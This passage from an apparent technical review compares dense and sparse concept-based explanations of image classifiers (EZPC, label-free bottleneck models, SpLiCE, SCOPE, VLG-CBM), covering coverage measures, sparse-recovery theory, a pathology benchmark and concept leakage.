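EZPC's full sum has the form that SURF requires, with the label's activations as the importances. It reproduces CLIP well across all classes, not just the winning one. The rank correlation between EZPC's and CLIP's class scores is 0.994 on ImageNet-100 and 0.924 on ImageNet-1k. The best method in Kumar and Ahuja's main comparison reached 0.366, but with a different model and only five concepts per class.

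However, EZPC shows the reader only ten of the sum's 4,751 terms, and the full sum is far from the simple calculation that Kumar and Ahuja require. They count two arithmetic operations per concept and class, so the full sum would take about 950,000 operations for 100 classes. They consider ICE's measure too complex at 614,000. Ten concepts per class would need only 2,000 operations, but Ozdemir and colleagues don't report how closely those ten terms reproduce CLIP's scores. Measuring this would be the most useful missing experiment, since it would test the list that the reader sees.

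SURF also has a limitation. It tests whether the numbers in an explanation add up to the prediction, but not whether the concept names are accurate. Random directions fail the test because the explanation has only one direction per class, and a single random direction can't reproduce the class score. But if someone rotated all of EZPC's axes at random and kept the old names, SURF would give exactly the same result, because the class scores would not change.

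### Models whose lists cover the decision

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) give the clearest comparison of dense and sparse sums in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They start from a trained image classifier and use GPT-3 to list concepts that help recognise each class. They then train a layer whose outputs follow CLIP's scores for those concepts, and fit a final linear layer to predict the class. Using the method of Wong and colleagues, they keep only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their ImageNet model has about 4,500 concepts.

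They also trained versions without the sparsity constraint. In both versions, the concepts are the same and the concept scores are dense, so the comparison isolates the effect of sparse weights:

| Dataset | Accuracy with sparse weights | Accuracy with dense weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 87.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 67.93% |
| CUB | 74.31% | 74.25% |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 48.25% |
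| ImageNet | 71.95% | 74.09% |

Sparse weights cost about two points on ImageNet, nearly five on Places365 and nothing on CUB, where the dense version began to overfit.

The dense and sparse models differ much more in their explanations than in their accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example in which the dense model confidently labels a photograph of a toy poodle a miniature poodle. The concepts that contribute most include "a poodle" and "long, curly hair" but also "a ram" and "a marshmallow". The top ten together account for almost none of the score, and the other 4,512 account for the rest. More generally, Oikarinen and colleagues report that the top five concepts explain only a few percent of a dense model's decision, but often 60 to 70 percent of a sparse model's. The dense figure is in the same range as the estimate for EZPC, although the two models share little besides CLIP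 and similar GPT-3 concepts.

People who look at the lists don't notice this difference. In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants saw two explanations of the same prediction, each listing five concepts, and chose the more reasonable one. Three people rated each of 350 images for each pair of models. Sixty-four percent rated the label-free model's explanations as more reasonable than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but whether the label-free model had sparse or dense weights made little difference to the ratings.

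Oikarinen and colleagues had expected sparsity to help, and suggest that it didn't because both versions often have similar top concepts and participants couldn't see how much of the decision those concepts explained. This is an important limitation of user studies in this debate. If participants rate a dense model's ranked list as relevant and informative, their ratings show that the list looks sensible, but it could still leave out nearly all of the evidence. The simplest remedy would be to print the coverage under the list. Oikarinen and colleagues' diagrams include something similar, a bar for the sum of all the other concepts.

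Better coverage also makes an explanation easier to act on. When the sparse ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet (a type of hat), the explanation showed a high activation for "a hat". Setting that activation to zero corrected the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues also corrected errors by editing the final weights. Changing ten of about 4.5 million weights corrected the predictions for 38 validation images but introduced errors on 17 others. They chose these examples by hand, and the 17 new errors show that editing even a sparse layer has side effects that are hard to foresee. But in a dense sum, each concept contributes a tiny share, so there is seldom a single concept to correct.

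A later study repeats the comparison in a harder setting. Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, trained a bottleneck model that learns new classes in phases without keeping images of the old ones. Its sparse version has 35 to 55 non-zero weights per class. They measured accuracy averaged over the phases:

| Dataset | Phases | Sparse weights | Dense weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.8% | 68.4% |
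| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 48.6% | 46.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 48.7% | 47.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 48.5% | 47.0% |

Here sparsity doesn't reduce accuracy in five of the six cases. The likely reason is specific to this setting. The model no longer has images of the old classes, so it trains on simulated concept scores for them. Javadi and colleagues suggest that a dense layer adapts too closely to the simulation. The result therefore doesn't change the finding that sparsity lowers accuracy in ordinary training.

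Javadi and colleagues also show a photograph of a sturgeon that both versions classify correctly. In the dense version, each top concept contributes little, and the sum of all the others dominates. This matches the poodle example, but it is a single image. It isn't an independent replication, because two of the researchers also worked on the label-free models.

A list can also cover the decision without a sparse final layer. The model by Shi and colleagues picks the largest products for each image. With only its top three concepts, it reached 79.16 percent accuracy, which is 97 percent of the full model's 81.74 percent. EZPC lacks this kind of sufficiency test. The test measures accuracy rather than coverage, and the two can differ, but the three-item list gives a reader most of what the model needs to choose the class.

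In all of these models, only a few concepts contribute much to each decision. This doesn't require a sparse concept code. The label-free models combine dense concept scores with sparse weights, and Shi and colleagues limit the number of products. The evidence in a dense sum can also be concentrated in a few features. In the scene dataset of Wong and colleagues, a dense layer did as well with ten features per class as with all of them. Whether a short list is enough has to be checked for each model, and often for each task.

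### Counting the concepts that contribute

The usual measure of sparsity, effective concepts per class, is not ideal for checking whether a short ranked list accounts for a prediction. It counts a model's non-zero weights, which makes it useful for limiting leakage, but it ignores which concepts are active for a given image. A class with 30 non-zero weights may depend on three of them for one photograph and on 20 for another. A model with thousands of non-zero weights could in principle base each decision on a few concepts.

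The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is calculated for each decision. A natural way to do this is to fix a share of the total contribution, such as 90 percent, and count how many concepts it takes to reach that share. If five concepts contribute 50, 25, 15, 6 and 4 percent, the answer is three. Coverage instead fixes the number of concepts and measures their share. NCC treats dense and sparse models alike, because a dense model also gets a low count whenever a few concepts dominate its decisions. It shares some of coverage's weaknesses, since it depends on how negative contributions are handled and changes when the concept axes are rotated.

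The Clarity metric, by contrast, can't show whether explanations need sparsity, because it scores sparser activations higher by definition. Suppose a dense model's top five concepts accounted for 90 percent of every decision. A reader who saw only those five would miss very little, but the model would still get a lower Clarity score because many of its concepts are active.

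## Whether dense scores name the right concepts

Contributions can add up to a prediction exactly and still carry the wrong names. Three directions in a plane are enough to show how:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.8, 0.6)

Suppose "horse", "stripes" and "zebra" are directions in a network's activation space, with zebra between the other two. A picture with only a horse in it has the activation (1, 0). Its dense scores are 1 for horse, 0 for stripes and 0.8 for zebra, which wrongly suggests that the picture also shows a zebra. The sparse code is correct, with 1 for horse and 0 for the other two.

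If the horse is standing in front of a striped awning, the activation is a + b = (1, 1), and the dense scores are 1, 1 and 1.4. "Zebra" has the highest score because it receives spillover from both of the other concepts, even though it is the only one of the three that isn't in the picture. Ranking the concepts by score therefore can't correct the error.

Sparse coding also gets the concepts wrong in this example. The true code, (1, 1, 0), has a total weight of 2, but 0.25 of "stripes" plus 1.25 of "zebra" also gives exactly (1, 1), with a total weight of only 1.5. A method that minimizes total weight therefore returns (0, 0.25, 1.25) and describes the picture as mostly zebra. Minimizing the number of active concepts wouldn't single out the true code either, because both codes use two. The error occurs even though the dictionary is fixed and correct, so it is separate from the errors sparse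 autoencoders can make by merging concepts when they learn their dictionary.

### How much overlap a sparse code can tolerate

Whether sparse coding works depends on how similar the directions in the dictionary are. The usual measure is mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. It is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that recovery works better when μ is smaller.

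A classical theorem makes this precise. According to *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019), a code that reproduces the activation exactly is the unique sparsest one if

number of active concepts < (1 + 1/μ)/2

*Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives the same condition in the form (2k − 1)μ < 1, where k is the number of active concepts. When it holds, minimising the total absolute weight finds the right code, and so does a simpler procedure that adds one concept at a time.

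In the zebra example μ is 0.8, so the limit is 1.125 and the guarantee covers one active concept. It would cover two if every pair of directions had a cosine below 0.33, and 25 if every cosine were below about 0.02.

The CLIP concept phrases that Ozdemir and colleagues use have a mean cosine of 0.69. The largest cosine can't be smaller than the mean, so the guarantee covers at most one active concept.

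The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it has to guarantee recovery for every combination of k concepts, even the hardest. With the same three directions, a picture of a horse and a zebra (a + c) has two active concepts, and sparse recovery finds the correct code for it. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* also cites work by Tropp showing that recovery often succeeds with many more active concepts than the guarantee allows. In his result, the probability of success is at least 1 − 2N·exp(−1/(8μ²k)) for a dictionary of N directions. For EZPC's phrases this lower bound is far below zero even with k = 1, so it doesn't guarantee recovery either.

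Centring, as in SpLiCE, brings the average cosine down to about zero. But the guarantee depends on the most similar pair, and Bhalla and colleagues pruned their vocabulary only where the cosine exceeded 0.9. By a standard bound, any dictionary of 15,000 directions in 512 dimensions has a largest overlap of at least 0.043, so the guarantee could never cover more than about a dozen concepts. SpLiCE uses 10 to 30. The theory therefore can't guarantee that its codes name the right concepts, so they have to be tested against known answers.

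### A test on cancer slides

*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on microscope slides of tumours. Classifiers can predict a tumour's type, and sometimes its mutations, from a slide. The researchers want to turn what these classifiers have learned into written hypotheses about which tissue features separate one group of patients from another. Wrong names would waste the time of the pathologist who has to check each hypothesis.

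Their dictionary has 989 terms, which they extracted from the captions of Quilt-1M, a set of about a million captioned images from pathologists' teaching videos. They kept descriptive terms such as "signet ring cell" and dropped diagnoses such as "carcinoma", so that class names couldn't leak into the explanation. PathGen-CLIP-L, a version of CLIP for pathology, turns the terms into directions and also embeds the small square tiles cut from each slide.

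They compared four ways of scoring the concepts:

- Dense: the cosine between each tile and every concept.
- Top 25: the same cosines, with all but the 25 highest per tile set to zero.
- SpLiCE per tile: a sparse code with about 25 active concepts for each tile.
- SCOPE: one sparse code for the whole slide, again with about 25 active concepts. The classifier first averages the tiles into a single vector, giving more weight to the tiles it considers relevant, and SpLiCE then decomposes that vector.

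The three tile-level methods each train a classifier on their own concept scores, whereas SCOPE trains an ordinary classifier on the tile embeddings and then decomposes its slide vectors.

To judge the results, Lazard and colleagues built MorphoRecoveryBench, a set of seven two-way classification tasks covering six organs. They used the medical literature to write short reference descriptions for eleven of the classes, and a pathologist approved them. The description of squamous lung cancer, for example, includes keratinisation, "squamous pearls" and bridges between cells.

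For each method, they averaged every concept's contribution over the slides and had GPT-5.2 turn the result into one to three sentences. GPT-5.2 also judged the text. Precision is the share of claims in the text that match the reference, recall is the share of reference features that the text mentions, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. nDCG@10 is calculated from the ranked list of concepts instead of the text. It is higher when more relevant concepts are near the top, and the best possible score is 1. The table also gives each classifier's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random positive slide above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

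| Method | F1 of the explanation | nDCG@10 | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 0.09 | 0.07 | – |
| Dense cosines per tile | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Top 25 cosines per tile | 0.31 | – | – |
| SpLiCE per tile | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| SCOPE | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The dense explanations were not detectably better than random ones (p = 0.58). Their F1 was zero for four of the eleven classes, including squamous lung cancer, for which SpLiCE per tile reached 0.60. Yet the dense classifier separated the two lung cancers with an AUROC of 0.95, so accurate predictions don't show that the concepts behind them are named correctly.

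Ranking concepts by their dense contributions put the wrong ones at the top here. nDCG@10, which depends only on the ranking, was also close to random, so GPT-5.2 having to fit a very long list of concepts into three sentences doesn't fully explain the dense method's poor results.

Keeping the 25 highest cosines nearly tripled F1, and SpLiCE raised it by about the same amount again. Most of the second gain was in recall, probably because the 25 highest cosines can be near-synonyms for one feature, whereas SpLiCE makes concepts compete, which leaves room for other features. The difference between SpLiCE per tile and SCOPE is not significant (p = 0.70), but SCOPE decomposed an average slide in 5.5 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 66.5 seconds for SpLiCE on all the tiles.

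A pathologist also graded 47 explanations independently of the judge, and the two sets of F1 scores correlated at 0.87. The pathologist's averages were 0.07 for dense cosines, 0.26 for SpLiCE per tile and 0.44 for SCOPE. The methods rank in the same order as in the table, but SpLiCE's 0.26 is well below the 0.47 reported there. The judge's average for those same SpLiCE explanations was 0.24, so the gap comes from which explanations the pathologist graded (twelve, from a single training run), not from the judge scoring too high. For SCOPE, the judge's average was somewhat higher than the pathologist's, at 0.52. Small differences between classes mean little, because when Lazard and colleagues repeated the writing and judging 20 times on unchanged concept lists, a typical class's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.09.

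Even SCOPE, the best method, is far from reliable. Its precision was 0.45, so more than half of its claims matched nothing in the reference. Some of those claims may be true but more specific than the reference. However, the most common error was naming a concept that doesn't belong in the organ. For example, SCOPE's text for one kidney cancer includes "sebaceous" differentiation, a feature of skin glands.

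### What besides sparsity decides the names

Lazard and colleagues varied the number of active concepts in SCOPE:

| Active concepts per slide | F1 | Precision | Recall | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
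| 150 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Average F1 was highest at 25, though 50 did about as well. The best number for an individual class ranged from 2 to 100. Someone studying a new disease can't know which number is best, because finding it requires the reference description that the method is supposed to replace.

The bottom row matters most for the debate about sparsity. Each explanation there uses 150 active concepts, or 15 percent of the dictionary, which few people would call readable. Its F1 was still more than three times that of the dense cosines. The comparison isn't clean, because SCOPE uses a different classifier, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from making concepts compete rather than from using only a few.

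The choice of encoder mattered as much as anything else. SCOPE's F1 fell from 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L to 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH, two other pathology models, although all three gave classifiers with an AUROC above 0.86. SpLiCE with a poorly suited encoder did slightly worse than simply keeping 25 cosines with a good one. Sparse coding can't separate concepts that the encoder doesn't separate. PathGen-CLIP-L, for example, gives almost identical vectors to two different things, "clear nucleus" and "corps ronds" (a type of abnormal skin cell). One such pair pushes μ close to 1, and then recovery is guaranteed only when a single concept in the whole dictionary is active.

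The vocabulary also limits accuracy, because no scoring method can name a feature that isn't in its dictionary. F1 was 0.26 with 97 terms, 0.48 with 423, and 0.50 with both 989 and 3,346. Adding the reference terms that the dictionary lacked raised F1 to 0.55. For one liver cancer, which had seven terms missing, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

### Dense scores are better at recognising a single concept

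One experiment in the supplement suggests the opposite. Lazard and colleagues chose 200 concepts relevant to the kidney. For each concept, they collected 200 image patches whose captions mention it and 200 whose captions don't, and had GPT-5.2 confirm that the concept was visible in the first group. They then measured how well each concept's score separated the two groups.

Dense cosines identified the patches showing a concept better than SpLiCE did, with an average AUROC of 0.731 compared with 0.582. But the cosines for many other concepts identified the same patches. On average, 83.0 dictionary entries reached an AUROC of at least 0.65 on a concept's patches with cosines, compared with 1.9 with SpLiCE. For example, patches showing clear cytoplasm had high cosines for "clear cytoplasm" (AUROC above 0.88) and the related "clear cell", but also for "corps ronds".

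Both results follow from how a sparse code assigns credit. If SpLiCE attributes a patch's clear cytoplasm to "clear cell", "clear cytoplasm" scores zero, the same as it would for a patch without clear cytoplasm. The test itself also accounts for part of the fall from 83.0 to 1.9. A score that is usually zero can reach an AUROC of 0.65 only if it is active on at least 30 percent of the positive patches, and with 25 active concepts out of 989, the average concept is active on 2.5 percent of patches. Since the average AUROC is 0.582, many of the correct concepts must have missed the threshold too.

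The better method therefore depends on the task. A pathologist would do better with the dense score when checking whether a patch contains clear cytoplasm. If they instead wanted to know which of 989 terms describes the patch, the dense scores would give them dozens of candidates and the sparse code would give them a much shorter list.

Lazard and colleagues simulated how this affects a classifier's explanation. They generated scores for 989 concepts, one of which was the true cause of the class and some of which were spuriously related to it. When the true concept had an AUROC of 0.75 and there were at least 15 spurious ones, the true concept's mean reciprocal rank was 0.3 or lower. A concept that always ranked third would score 0.33. They drew the spurious scores independently, whereas the scores of real overlapping concepts are correlated, so the exact numbers may not apply to real data.

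When concepts really overlap, the classifier's weights are not unique, a problem that the simulation leaves out. In the zebra example, the dense score for "zebra" always equals 0.8 times the score for "horse" plus 0.6 times the score for "stripes". A classifier that relies on "horse" alone has weights of 1 for "horse" and 0 for "stripes" and "zebra". A classifier with weights of 0.2, −0.6 and 1 for the same three concepts makes exactly the same predictions. For a picture of a plain horse, the second classifier's contributions are 0.2 from "horse" and 0.8 from "zebra". Both classifiers' lists of contributions are exact, and training does not favor the one that correctly ranks "horse" first.

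The pathology dictionary has 989 concepts in a 768-dimensional space, so there are at least 221 independent ways to change the weights on the dense scores without changing any prediction. Setting all but 25 scores per tile to zero breaks the exact linear relationships among the scores that make this possible, and so does SpLiCE. This may be one reason even the crude cut to 25 helped so much.

### Correct about the disease or faithful to the classifier

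MorphoRecoveryBench measures correctness by comparing each explanation with a reference description of the tumour, regardless of which features the classifier used. If a classifier relied on staining differences between hospitals, an explanation that named those differences would be faithful but would get an F1 of zero.

The contributions in the dense explanations add up exactly to the output of the classifier's concept-based branch, as SpLiCE's do in the other version, so both are equally faithful by that standard. Lazard and colleagues suspect that the dense classifier exploits spurious concept scores instead of the correct ones. If so, the dense explanations accurately describe a classifier whose inputs have misleading names. The experiment would then show that an exact sum and a ranking don't guarantee correct names, but not that the dense lists misrepresent the computation.

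Because each tile-level method trains its own classifier, the experiment also compares different classifiers and not different explanations of the same one. SCOPE avoids this by explaining an ordinary classifier after training. If w holds the classifier's weights, cⱼ is the direction of concept j and uⱼ its sparse weight, then

log-odds of the class = Σⱼ uⱼ(cⱼ · w) + ρ + constant

where ρ is whatever the concepts leave out. This equation would hold for any code, however bad, because ρ absorbs the error. A more useful check is to drop ρ and classify from the concepts alone. The average AUROC then fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, although on one breast cancer task it fell from 0.92 to 0.86. The concepts' total explained between 72 and 97 percent of the variation in the full output. SCOPE's lists are thus reasonably faithful on most tasks, and noticeably less so on some.

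The study doesn't compare SCOPE with a dense counterpart, such as an EZPC-style ranking of the slide vector's dense contributions, so it doesn't show how well a dense explanation of the same classifier would have done.

Two other features of the design put the dense method at a disadvantage. In Lazard and colleagues' formulas, only SpLiCE uses centred vectors. Centring the images subtracts each concept's typical score, which could improve a dense ranking too, so part of the gap may be due to centring rather than sparsity. The dictionary was also deliberately large and general. Earlier pathology methods used dense scores with a few dozen concepts chosen for the task, so far fewer wrong concepts could rank highly. Lazard and colleagues didn't test dense scores with a small dictionary, so their conclusion that sparsity is necessary applies to large, general ones.

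### Why EZPC's names may be better

EZPC's lists for ImageNet-100 look much better than random. For the macaw, the top ten include "parrot", "bright plumage" and "red, blue, and yellow feathers". This is partly because its vocabulary comes from the class names, so many of the phrases suit some class by design. Another reason is that its weights come from the label's text, so a phrase can rank high only if CLIP scores it as similar to the label. The pathology classifiers, by contrast, learned their weights from slides alone. EZPC also trains its directions instead of using CLIP's as they are.

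Comparing a list with the label can make the list look right whatever the picture shows, as with the hammock in the list for "sea". Ozdemir and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

There is some evidence that EZPC's individual concepts respond to the right thing. The nine images with the highest score for "a red background" all show prominent red tones, and the nine for "large wings" all show birds. In photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, the image region with the highest score for "a blue-gray body" was on the bird 96.7 percent of the time. For "a red face" the figure was 1.7 percent. But this localisation test covers one species and two phrases that the researchers picked by hand, and dense cosines passed the same kind of test fairly well in pathology. It also doesn't show how many of the other phrases would have highlighted the bird. There could be a great many,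 because the average cosine between EZPC's trained directions is 0.75.

A smaller vocabulary might make the top-ten lists more accurate, though Ozdemir and colleagues didn't check this when they trained EZPC on random subsets of its phrases. EZPC agreed with CLIP on 93 percent of ImageNet-100 images with all 4,751 phrases, 89 percent with 1,000, and 69 percent with 250. Most of the vocabulary therefore contributes little to the predictions, but it adds thousands of candidates for the top ten.

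Their bird examples suggest that it would be worth checking whether dense scores name the right concepts. The concept set for the bird dataset has only 370 phrases, so they merged it with the ImageNet phrases, making the dictionary large and general, like the one in pathology. The resulting top-ten lists include "chili peppers" for the American goldfinch and "a Doberman" for the red-faced cormorant.

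## Whether a dense concept layer carries information its labels do not name

A concept's score can respond to the right thing and still carry information that its name doesn't cover. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Because training rewards good recommendations, it may shift the tumour-grade score slightly whenever the cancer has spread. A clinician who corrects the grade then also erases the information about the spread, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

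A concept layer leaks when its scores carry information that their labels do not name. Dense scores make leakage easy because a graded score can hold much more than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can hold, and enough scores together can hold everything in the activation.

### How a linear head can undo the concepts

Suppose an activation has only two entries, v₁ and v₂, and a classifier's score for "cardinal" is 3v₁ − v₂. Someone inserts a layer with two absurd concepts, "pizza" with the score v₁ + v₂ and "trombone" with the score v₁ − v₂. A new classifier that sees only these scores can give "pizza" a weight of 1 and "trombone" a weight of 2:

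(v₁ + v₂) + 2(v₁ − v₂) = 3v₁ − v₂

This is the original classifier exactly, although its explanation now says that a cardinal is one part pizza and two parts trombone.

The same works at any size. Let the rows of W be m concept directions, so that the scores are s = Wv. If W has as many independent rows as v has entries, p, there is a matrix W⁺ that reverses it, with W⁺Wv = v for every v. A classifier with weights u on the activation then satisfies

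u · v = u · (W⁺s) = (W⁺ᵀu) · s

so weights of W⁺ᵀu on the concept scores give identical outputs. The concept names appear nowhere in the argument. It does require a dense head, since W⁺ᵀu generally has no zeros, and raw scores. A sigmoid would stop a linear head from undoing the layer exactly, but many bottleneck models pass the head the scores from before the sigmoid.

Random directions are practically always independent, so p of them are enough. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this and also cover smaller layers. With m random directions, the best possible head has an average squared error of at most

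σ²(1 − m/p)‖u‖² when m < p, and 0 when m ≥ p

where σ² is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The reason is that m random directions span a random m-dimensional slice of the space, which on average contains a share m/p of the squared length of u. The error comes from the part of u outside the slice.

A classifier can tolerate some error in its scores before its labels change. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which a dense head kept the original accuracy with only about p/2 concepts. In one, by Yan and co-workers (2023), random words did about as well as carefully chosen concepts once there were enough words. The dense classifiers of Lazard and colleagues recognised tumours accurately, but their explanations were no better than random. The theorem may also help explain this result,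 since their 989 terms outnumber the 768 entries of the embedding.

### Limiting how many concepts a class can use

High accuracy is not evidence that a concept layer has learned its concepts. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models only at the same number of effective concepts per class (NEC). At an NEC of 5, classes use five concepts on average, which is too few to rebuild most activations.

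They tested this with layers of random, untrained directions. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 and, for the random layers, also the average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30. "Label-free" is the model by Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average | Label-free, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 77.45% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
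| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 39.63% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 40.13% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 61.97% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 73.44% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

How well a low NEC controls leakage depends on the underlying network. An NEC of 5 separates random concepts from chosen ones fairly well on CLIP's features, but not on the bird dataset with a ResNet-18. There, five random directions per class reach 68.91 percent accuracy, 15 points more than the label-free model's named concepts. The random layer had more directions to choose from (512, compared with the label-free model's 208 concepts in De Santis and colleagues' experiments). But the main reason is probably that this ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so its activations form a cluster for each species and a few random directions are enough to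 identify the right one. CLIP was not trained on these classes, and on its features the random layer reaches only 25.37 percent.

A low NEC also makes the list of concepts that readers see more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49 percent of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81 percent of LaBo's and 98 percent of LM4CV's. For VLG-CBM, 0.12 percent changed, but its classes already used five concepts on average, so there was little to remove.

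### What EZPC's vocabulary size suggests

EZPC uses 4,751 concept phrases, and its main results use a version of CLIP with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. If the phrases' text vectors span that space, a dense head with freely chosen weights could reproduce CLIP from the raw phrase scores alone. It could also do so with thousands of random words whose vectors span the space.

Ozdemir and colleagues tested smaller vocabularies on ImageNet-100 by drawing phrases at random, three times for each size, and training EZPC on each draw:

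| Concepts | Same label as CLIP | Harmonic mean of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 69.05% | 0.558 |
| 500 | 80.95% | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 89.09% | 0.672 |
| 2,000 | 91.73% | 0.680 |
| 3,000 | 92.58% | 0.682 |
| 4,751 | 92.92% | 0.682 |

Agreement rises by 20 points as the number of concepts grows to 1,000, about the size of the embedding, and by less than four points after that. The choice of phrases also seems to matter little. At 1,000 concepts, each draw leaves out nearly four fifths of the vocabulary, yet the standard deviation between draws was a third of a percentage point. Both results would be expected if the concepts mainly serve as coordinates for CLIP's embedding. If so, 93 percent agreement shows that EZPC has kept CLIP's information, but not that CLIP's decisions depend on the concepts the labels name, such as snake charmers and red crests.

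The experiment doesn't prove this. All the phrases come from a list that GPT-3 wrote for ImageNet's classes, so even randomly drawn phrases are relevant, and adding more could help because they describe more of what matters. EZPC also differs from the theorem's setting, where the concepts are fixed and the head is free. EZPC uses the label's own concept scores as the weights and trains the directions instead. That is why it failed without training, even though a free head could have recovered CLIP from the same phrase scores.

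One hundred perpendicular directions that span the text vectors of the 100 labels would reproduce all of CLIP's scores exactly, yet with 250 directions agreement falls to 69 percent. A likely cause is the matching loss, which holds each direction near its phrase, although training also used only 80 of the 100 classes.

A direct test would be to train EZPC on thousands of random words, with the same losses, and see whether agreement drops. Ozdemir and colleagues don't report this test. In their closest experiment, they removed the matching loss and accuracy didn't drop, so EZPC's accuracy doesn't depend on the tie to the phrases.

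### Measuring leakage directly

NEC limits how much information the head can use, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts carry. Parisini and colleagues define two measures that do. Both use mutual information, I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty itself. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it and y the class. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that the score carries about the class:

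CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two concept scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The subtraction matters because true concepts also predict the class and one another. A beak makes "bird" more likely without any leakage.

Suppose two independent concepts are each present half the time, and the class is positive if at least one is present. Knowing whether the first concept is present removes 38 percent of the uncertainty about the class. Let the first concept's score be 0.9 when it is present, 0.3 when only the second concept is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the score identifies the first concept perfectly, so no measure of concept accuracy at that cut-off would reveal leakage. But the class is positive whenever the score is above 0.2, so knowing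 the score removes all the uncertainty about the class, and the concepts-task leakage is 0.62.

Parisini and colleagues found the same thing in trained models. Two bottleneck models for images of simple 3D shapes both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy and the other fell 67 percentage points below a head trained on the true values. Across eight datasets, this loss correlated with both concepts-task leakage (0.49 to 0.84) and interconcept leakage (0.41 to 0.86).

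They also varied how the models were built and found four choices that raise leakage:

- Giving concept accuracy too little weight in training. More weight reduces leakage, but not to zero.
- Using a richer score than the concept needs. For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and replacing each score with a vector allows still more.
- Leaving out concepts that the task requires. This raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the remaining concepts absorbed the missing information.
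- Using a head that is too simple for the task. A linear head leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons when the true rule was non-linear.

The last two findings complicate the case for sparsity, because a small vocabulary is more likely to be incomplete and a head with few weights is less flexible than a dense one. If the concepts and the head are trained together, restricting the head could make the concepts carry more hidden information. Parisini and colleagues didn't test sparse heads, so this is a conjecture, and it wouldn't apply to models whose concept layer is trained first and then frozen.

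Both measures need true labels for every concept, which CLIP-based methods usually lack. Parisini and colleagues expect these methods to leak too, since the geometry of CLIP's embeddings may carry task information beyond the named concepts, but they have not measured this leakage.

### Labels that already contain the class

VLG-CBM itself shows that a sparse head can leak. It labels its training images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. The detector searches each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. If "red crest" is listed only for cardinals, only photographs of cardinals can receive that label. Learning to predict "red crest" is then nearly the same task as learning to recognise cardinals.

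De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing every concept name with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of the original network, and it needed only one or two concepts per prediction (an NCC of about 1.5). Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this kind of leakage, because one concept is enough to encode the class.

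When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and it again depended on how many concepts the model could use. With five contributing concepts, the corrected VLG-CBM reached 69.12 percent. Srivastava and colleagues obtained 68.91 percent from untrained random directions with the same type of network, although the two studies limit the number of concepts slightly differently. Much of VLG-CBM's original lead on this dataset may therefore have come from how it labelled the images.

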